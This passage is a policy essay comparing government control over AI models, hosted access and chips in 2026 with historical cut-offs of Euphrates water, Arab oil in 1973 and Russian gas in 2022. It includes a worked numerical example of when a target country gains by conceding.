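The lag stays small only while someone keeps publishing good models. According to Transpacifica, Chinese laboratories provided nearly all of the world's up-to-date open language models in July 2026. If they stopped and nobody replaced them, the lag would grow by about a month every month.

That July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). The limits might apply only to future models. Ten days later, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, took this as a sign that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

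In October the government published a draft. According to Shivam, it covers 23 AI technologies, and its thresholds for large models include 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The 10<sup>26</sup> figure matches the one in the withdrawn American rule. Public consultation ended on 15 November.

Under China's draft, foreigners could keep using hosted Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, but the state would oversee the transfer of a controlled model to servers abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The American order of June 2026, by contrast, stopped foreigners from using hosted models. China's approach makes more sense for a government that wants to keep its leverage, because it can still cut off hosted users later.

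So far Beijing has been careful not to alarm customers. On 22 October an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad. It said that AI companies could continue commercialisation "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The columnist Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that China is letting models flow while making clear that it can stop them.

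Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of new models before release. They link these decisions to the draft, but Alibaba had already kept its best model private in the spring, apparently for business reasons. Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 in August, after security reviews.

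A Chinese threat to stop publishing model weights would work slowly, much as the American chip controls do. Foreign users would keep every model they had downloaded and miss only the improvements, which would give them time to find other suppliers. China would also lose some of the influence that free models have brought it. Nvidia is already working with other developers to expand the supply of open models, and it would gain if China stopped publishing, since those models need chips to run on.

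## How withholding a copyable good differs from withholding water, oil or gas

A farmer below a closed dam has only the water in his tanks, which he cannot copy the way a user can copy a published model. Governments withheld physical goods from one another long before they could withhold AI. Three well-known attempts, involving a river, oil and natural gas, happened long enough ago that their results can now be seen.

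### The Euphrates in January 1990

The Euphrates rises in Turkey and flows through Syria into Iraq. In January 1990 Turkey closed the gates of its new Atatürk Dam and almost stopped the river for 30 days, according to Wolf and Newton's *Case Study Transboundary Dispute Resolution*. Turkey wanted to start filling the reservoir and demanded nothing from its neighbours. It had sent extra water downstream for 50 days beforehand to soften the effect, The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Downstream Fears Feed Tensions*.

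In 1987 Turkey promised Syria an average of 500 cubic metres a second, or about 16 billion cubic metres a year, according to UN-ESCWA's *Euphrates River Basin*. Thirty days at that rate is about 1.3 billion cubic metres, or 8 per cent of the annual amount, so Turkey could stop the river for a month and still keep its promise over the year. Turgul and Warner (2025), in *Multilevel Hydropolitics in the Euphrates–Tigris River Basin*, find that Turkey has continued to keep the promise.

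Still, the closure had shown Syria and Iraq what Turkey could do. In mid-1990 the Turkish president, Turgut Özal, threatened to restrict the flow unless Syria stopped supporting Kurdish rebels in southern Turkey, according to World's Water's *Turkey's Ataturk Dam a weapon of war?*. Syria went on sheltering the rebels' leader for eight years. It also refused to sign security agreements with Turkey without a formal water agreement. Daoudy's *Asymmetric Power* (2009) uses this as its main example of how a weaker downstream country can compensate for its position by linking water to something the stronger country wants.

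Turkey's threat over the river had not made Syria give up the rebels. Syria did so in October 1998, about two months after Turkey threatened military action, in an agreement that included no Turkish concession on water.

The stoppage also brought together Turkey's neighbours Syria and Iraq, which were bitter rivals. In 1990 they agreed to divide the Euphrates water that reached Syria, with 42 per cent for Syria and 58 per cent for Iraq. Turkish newspapers reported that Iraq would cut off Turkey's oil, which Iraq denied. A cutoff could have done some damage, since Iraq was due to supply 7 million of the 22 million tonnes Turkey planned to import that year, according to MEES's *Iraq Denies Stopping Oil Shipments to Turkey Over Euphrates Issue* (1990).

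A dam also has physical limits as a means of pressure. The Atatürk reservoir holds nearly 49 billion cubic metres, less than two years of the river's natural flow, and once it is full it can't hold back any more. Turkey also wanted electricity from the dam, which required letting water through the turbines and on towards Syria.

### The Arab oil embargo

In October 1973, during Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, the Arab oil producers stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands. They wanted the return of the territory Israel had captured in 1967, the granting of the Palestinians' rights, and a change in the status of Jerusalem. Because an embargoed country could buy oil through someone else, most of the producers also reduced their total exports. They planned to cut a further 5 per cent every month until their demands were met, according to Licklider's *The Power of Oil* (1988).

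Venezuela and Iran never joined the 1973 oil embargo, and according to Resources for the Future's *Reflections on the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago*, rerouting oil spared the targets any major disruption. The oil companies spread the shortage so evenly that the Dutch, though embargoed, lost no more of their supply than their neighbours did. The main damage came from the price, which rose fourfold for every importer, including countries that the producers had declared friendly.

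Licklider studied five governments' policies towards Israel from 1967 to 1982. The Dutch made a small concession early, when they signed a European statement on 6 November 1973 that leaned towards the Arab position. The Arab oil producers then spared the other European countries the December cut in oil supplies but kept the embargo on the Netherlands. The Dutch apparently offered nothing more. Their neighbours had refused to share oil with them, and relented partly because the Dutch threatened to stop exporting natural gas.

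Japan looked like the ideal target, because imported oil had supplied 71 per cent of its energy in 1970. The producers apparently asked it to break diplomatic and economic ties with Israel, give the Arab states military help and put pressure on Washington. Japan threatened to "reconsider" its policy towards Israel and promised the Arab states up to $3.3 billion in aid, but never carried out the threat or paid much of the aid. The producers declared Japan friendly on 25 December even though it had met none of their demands.

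The embargo ended in March 1974 (Crescentini 2024, *Energy as Weapon*). Licklider concludes that it had little or no short-term effect on the five governments' policies. All five spoke more favourably of the Palestinians over the following years, but he attributes this largely to the producers' new wealth. Suppliers rarely get rich by withholding a good, but the higher oil price had made the producers important customers, whom exporters don't like to offend.

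Some scholars dispute that the embargo failed. The economist Klaus Knorr listed the events of 1973 among four examples of successful economic coercion, and *Political dynamics of economic sanctions*, a study of Arab oil embargoes, concludes that scholars have exaggerated how ineffective sanctions are. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as success. The producers got friendlier statements from Japan and the Netherlands, and European governments refused to let American planes use their bases to resupply Israel. But the producers had asked for something much closer to a break with Israel or a cut in trade with it, and no target government did either.

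*The Oil Weapon*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, identifies two general problems with withholding oil. It is hard to hurt only hostile countries, and producers lose revenue in the long run. Russia seemed able to avoid the first problem because it sent most of its gas to Europe through pipelines.

### Russian gas in 2022

Unlike a tanker's cargo, pipeline gas can be delivered only where the pipeline runs. In April 2022, two months after invading Ukraine, Russia began cutting off some European countries completely. It also sent Europe as a whole far less gas than its contracts required, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy (2022). ECFR's *Own goal* says Russia wanted to worsen Europe's existing energy crisis so that European governments would reduce their support for Ukraine. Russia's pipeline gas exports to the European Union fell from almost 146 billion cubic metres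 in 2021 to about 62 billion in 2022.

Russia caused only part of the fall in Europe's imports of its gas. In March 2022 the European Commission published its own plan to cut those imports by about 100 billion cubic metres that year, and in September saboteurs damaged the Nord Stream pipelines to Germany. But Russia's decision to withhold gas brought Europe most of the way to the Commission's target, so it is hard to see what Russia expected to gain once Europe had decided to stop relying on its gas.

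In late August, gas in Europe cost more than ten times as much as it had a few years earlier, and some factories closed. But governments subsidised bills, companies imported liquefied gas by ship, and support for Ukraine continued.

Russia's losses came later. High prices gave Gazprom, the state gas company, a record profit in the first half of 2022. But it could not redirect the gas, because the pipes from its western fields led to Europe. It sold China only 5.4 billion cubic metres more that year, after losing most of a European market of 140 billion, according to Atlantic Council's *Russia is losing the energy war as Putin's winter gas attack backfires*. Gazprom cut production by a fifth, DW reported. In 2023 its revenue fell by 40 per cent and the taxes it paid roughly halved, according to Re: Russia's *The Triumph of Herostratus*.

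### Wars, treaties and courts

These three cases are fairly typical of economic sanctions. A standard catalogue by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases up to 1990. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five. He thought force, or the threat of it, had settled 18 of the others, as it later settled the dispute between Turkey and Syria.

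Disputes over water rarely lead to war between states. Wolf, Yoffe and Giordano (2003), in *International Waters*, catalogued 1,831 events from 1948 to 1999 between states that share rivers, and classified 1,228 as cooperative and 507 as hostile. Only 37 disputes involved violence, and 30 of those were between Israel and a neighbour. States signed 157 water treaties over the same period. These counts suggest that most governments prefer to bargain, but they don't measure how often a government that stops a river gets what it wants, because the catalogue includes speeches and joint projects as well as closed dams.

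States that share a river can still come close to fighting over it. In 1975, as new dams filled in Turkey and Syria, Iraq claimed that the flow of the Euphrates had fallen from its usual 920 cubic metres a second to 197. According to Wolf and Newton, Syria closed its airspace to Iraqi planes, and both countries reportedly sent troops to the border before Saudi Arabia arranged an agreement.

Research reviewed in *Water weaponization in the Syrian conflict* (Daoudy, 2020) finds that water becomes a weapon more often within states than between them. A state's courts and ministries can order supply, but in a civil war perhaps nobody will obey them. The jihadist group ISIS gained control over water supplies when it captured the Mosul Dam in Iraq, but Turgul and Warner point out that any interruption also hurt its own supporters, who lived among the people it wanted to punish.

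Courts can restrain an upstream user in peacetime, though not always quickly. In 2016 India's Supreme Court ordered the state of Karnataka to release water from the Cauvery river to Tamil Nadu, downstream. Rioters burned buses in Bengaluru and Karnataka's legislature voted to keep the water for drinking, but the state resumed releases within weeks. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ordered Nebraska to pay Kansas $3.7 million for the losses it caused by taking more than its share of a river the two states divide. The water was worth far more to Nebraska's farmers than to those in Kansas, so Nebraska could have paid for the damage and still profited. The court therefore made it pay another $1.8 million out of its gains.

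Legislators and ministers can also stop a utility from withholding water. Since 1999, the law has barred water companies in England and Wales from disconnecting households for unpaid bills. If a company fails, the minister or the regulator can ask a court to appoint an administrator to maintain the water supply. American law gives customers less protection. In 2014, a federal judge refused to stop Detroit from disconnecting thousands of households with overdue bills.

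In April 2022 Germany's economy ministry put Gazprom's German subsidiary under the control of a federal regulator. The subsidiary owned the country's largest gas storage site, which was almost empty. The regulator kept the company running and Germany refilled the site. But Russia then imposed sanctions on the subsidiary and stopped supplying it, so Germany had to buy replacement gas at very high prices. Like the Dutch minister who intervened at Nexperia, Germany could control only the part of the business on its own soil.

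### Seven goods compared

| Good | Rival? | How soon the target feels the loss | How well the supplier can aim it | Cost to the supplier | Can supply resume? | Leakage | Can an authority seize it and keep it working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River water | Yes | Days to a season | Poorly; everyone downstream suffers | Lost electricity | Quickly, but too late for a dead crop | Little | Yes, by holding the dam |
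| Oil | Yes | Weeks | Poorly; traders reroute it | Lost sales, sometimes offset by higher prices | Quickly | High | Yes, with skilled staff |
| Pipeline gas | Yes | Days to months, depending on storage | Fairly well, by country | High if the pipes reach no other buyer | Only while pipes and buyers remain | Some, through neighbours and ships | Local storage, but not foreign fields |
| AI chips | Yes | Months to years | Fairly well | Lost sales, small in a shortage | Yes, once production and permits allow | Smuggling and rental abroad | Delivered chips, but not foreign factories |
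| Rented compute | Yes | When the notice period ends | Very well | Lost rent, small in a shortage | Yes, if nobody else has taken the chips | Other landlords and intermediaries | Yes, if the data centre is on its territory |
| Hosted access | Only when chips are short | Hours | Well by account, badly by nationality | Lost fees and trust | Within hours | Resellers and distillation | Only with the weights, chips and staff |
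| Published weights | No | No loss of existing models | Not at all | Lost influence if it stops publishing | Later versions can | Complete | No need; anyone with a copy and chips can run it |

An oil importer can prepare for an embargo by filling tanks. Installed chips are also a kind of stockpile. Hosted access is more like electricity, since a customer cannot store next month's answers. The nearest thing to a reserve is a second model that the customer has already tested and can switch to. This could be another company's hosted model, or a model with published weights that the customer has enough compute to run.

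Suppliers also differ in what they still have after refusing to sell. Oil that the Arab producers did not pump in 1973 stayed in the ground, and they could sell it later at the higher price. A compute supplier cannot sell unused computing time later. In a shortage, however, it can cut off one customer and use the same chips to serve another. Anthropic could have replaced a lost customer in 2026 because plenty of others were waiting, while Gazprom had nowhere to send its surplus gas.

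AI differs most from a river in the last column. An army that captures a dam can open and close the gates, and may keep it running with the local engineers. A government that seizes a data centre gets the chips, but the weights may be somewhere else. If it gets the weights too, it has a working model that it can copy as often as it likes, although it would need its own engineers to maintain and improve it. A copyable good is therefore harder to seize remotely, but much harder for the original owner to win back once somebody has seized it.

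### When conceding is worth it

An invented example shows how the speed of a loss and the ease of replacing the good can offset each other. Suppose a supplier demands a concession that would cause the target a loss of 50, in any unit that can also measure losses from the cut-off. If conceding would restore the supply at once, the target should concede only when it expects to lose more than 50 from the cut-off.

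Suppose first that the supplier withdraws hosted access. The target loses 10 in the first week, but its users gradually switch to other models, so the weekly loss halves every four weeks. Each week's loss is therefore about 0.841 times the previous week's, and the total after *n* weeks is 10 × (1 − 0.841<sup>*n*</sup>) ÷ (1 − 0.841). This total passes 50 in the tenth week, so conceding would make sense only if the target expected the cut-off to last at least ten weeks.

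If users switch faster, so that the weekly loss halves every two weeks, the total never exceeds about 34. The target should then refuse the supplier's demand, however long the cutoff lasts.

Under a ban on new chips, by contrast, the target loses only 0.5 in the first week because its old chips still work, but it loses 0.5 more each week as it falls further behind.

| Total loss after | Hosted access, loss halves every 4 weeks | Hosted access, loss halves every 2 weeks | Chip ban |
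|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 4 weeks | 31 | 26 | 5 |
| 10 weeks | 52 | 33 | 27.5 |
| 14 weeks | 57 | 34 | 52.5 |
| 26 weeks | 62 | 34 | 175.5 |

The target's total loss from the chip ban reaches 50, the same as its loss from conceding, in week 14 and keeps rising, while its loss from withheld hosted access levels off. If withholding hosted access doesn't make the target concede early, it therefore won't work later. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. In the slower-switching version of the example, the target would lose about 25 in three weeks, half of what it would lose by conceding.

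The target also has to believe that conceding will work. Under the slow version, it would lose about 63 in total even if the cut-off lasted for ever. Conceding would lose it 50, so it should concede only if it is at least 80 per cent sure of getting its supply back. The Dutch had good reason to be less sure than that after November 1973, when they signed the statement and the embargo continued.

The weekly figures for chips are probably too high. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. If a target started level with its rivals and added no compute while theirs grew at that rate, it would have 78 per cent of their compute after 14 weeks, 40 per cent after one year and 16 per cent after two. The loss at 14 weeks hardly seems large enough to force a major concession, and a real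 chip ban would probably take years to do enough damage. The loss would also stop growing if the target learned to make good chips itself, as China is trying to do.

A more basic problem is that the example treats the target as one person weighing gains and losses, an assumption Licklider criticises in much of the work on sanctions. In practice, particular politicians make the decisions. In 1973 no prominent politician in the five countries he studied changed position on Israel, and no significant party attacked its government for handling the crisis badly. A leader may refuse to concede because giving in to foreigners would end his career, even if the country would be better off. The slow harm from a chip ban is especially easy for leaders to ignore because much of it will fall on their successors.

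### Whether intangible goods make weaker levers

Published model weights clearly give their supplier less power than water, oil or gas would, because anyone who has the weights can copy them. Syria had no such option with the water of the Euphrates in 1987.

The argument doesn't apply to hosted access, because the customer never gets a copy of the model. The supplier can restore the service as fast as it stopped it, and withholding it won't make a reservoir overflow or force a gas field to shut down. An AI company can also cut off a single account, while Russia needed pipelines to target its gas cuts at particular countries.

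Physical goods in the AI supply chain don't always give a supplier more leverage than digital ones. Chips are as tangible as oil, but a buyer can keep using them after deliveries stop. A supplier that wants quick results is better off withholding a service it still controls, whether a hosted model or a rented data centre. Competition limits the leverage from hosted access, because most users of one leading model can switch to another or fall back on published weights, whereas a farmer who loses access to a river has no second river to use.

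Just Security argues that AI is more dangerous to depend on than oil because most commodities come from many suppliers, while a handful of companies control AI. This describes advanced chips better than it describes models, and it overstates the contrast with commodities. The same article reports that the conflict with Iran has disrupted the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's daily oil and gas supply passes. Russia dominated gas supply to several European countries in 2022 but failed to change their policy on Ukraine. Concentrated supply makes a cut-off painful, but to succeed, the supplier must also hold out longer than the target takes to find an alternative.

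A supplier that withholds hosted access also loses its customers' trust. Western Europe had bought Soviet and then Russian gas for about half a century, even during the worst years of the Cold War. Russia had interrupted deliveries before, during a dispute with Ukraine in 2009, but ECFR calls 2022 the first time it decided to cut supplies to its EU customers drastically. Customers who had long called Russia a reliable supplier then spent billions on liquefied gas terminals, which they will keep using whatever Russia promises.

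An AI company could lose its customers even faster, because they have no pipeline to replace. It could also win them back faster for the same reason, if its model were clearly the best. Cursor took OpenAI's newest models in December 2026, a little over three months after OpenAI announced it was leaving.

Much of the loss from a cut-off may fall on someone other than the party that ordered it. The Russian state owned most of Gazprom and lost tax revenue when the company shrank. The American government lost very little directly when it ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners. Anthropic lost sales, and other American developers had to reassure foreign customers about an order they could not prevent. A government that loses so little directly has less reason to hold back than the companies would like.

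A hospital or bank that has been through one cut-off may stay with its supplier but pay a little extra to keep another model ready. In the invented example, this would be enough to turn the slow switch into the fast one. The supplier would still have the customer's business, but the customer would lose at most 34 from another cut-off, so threatening one could no longer win a concession worth 50.
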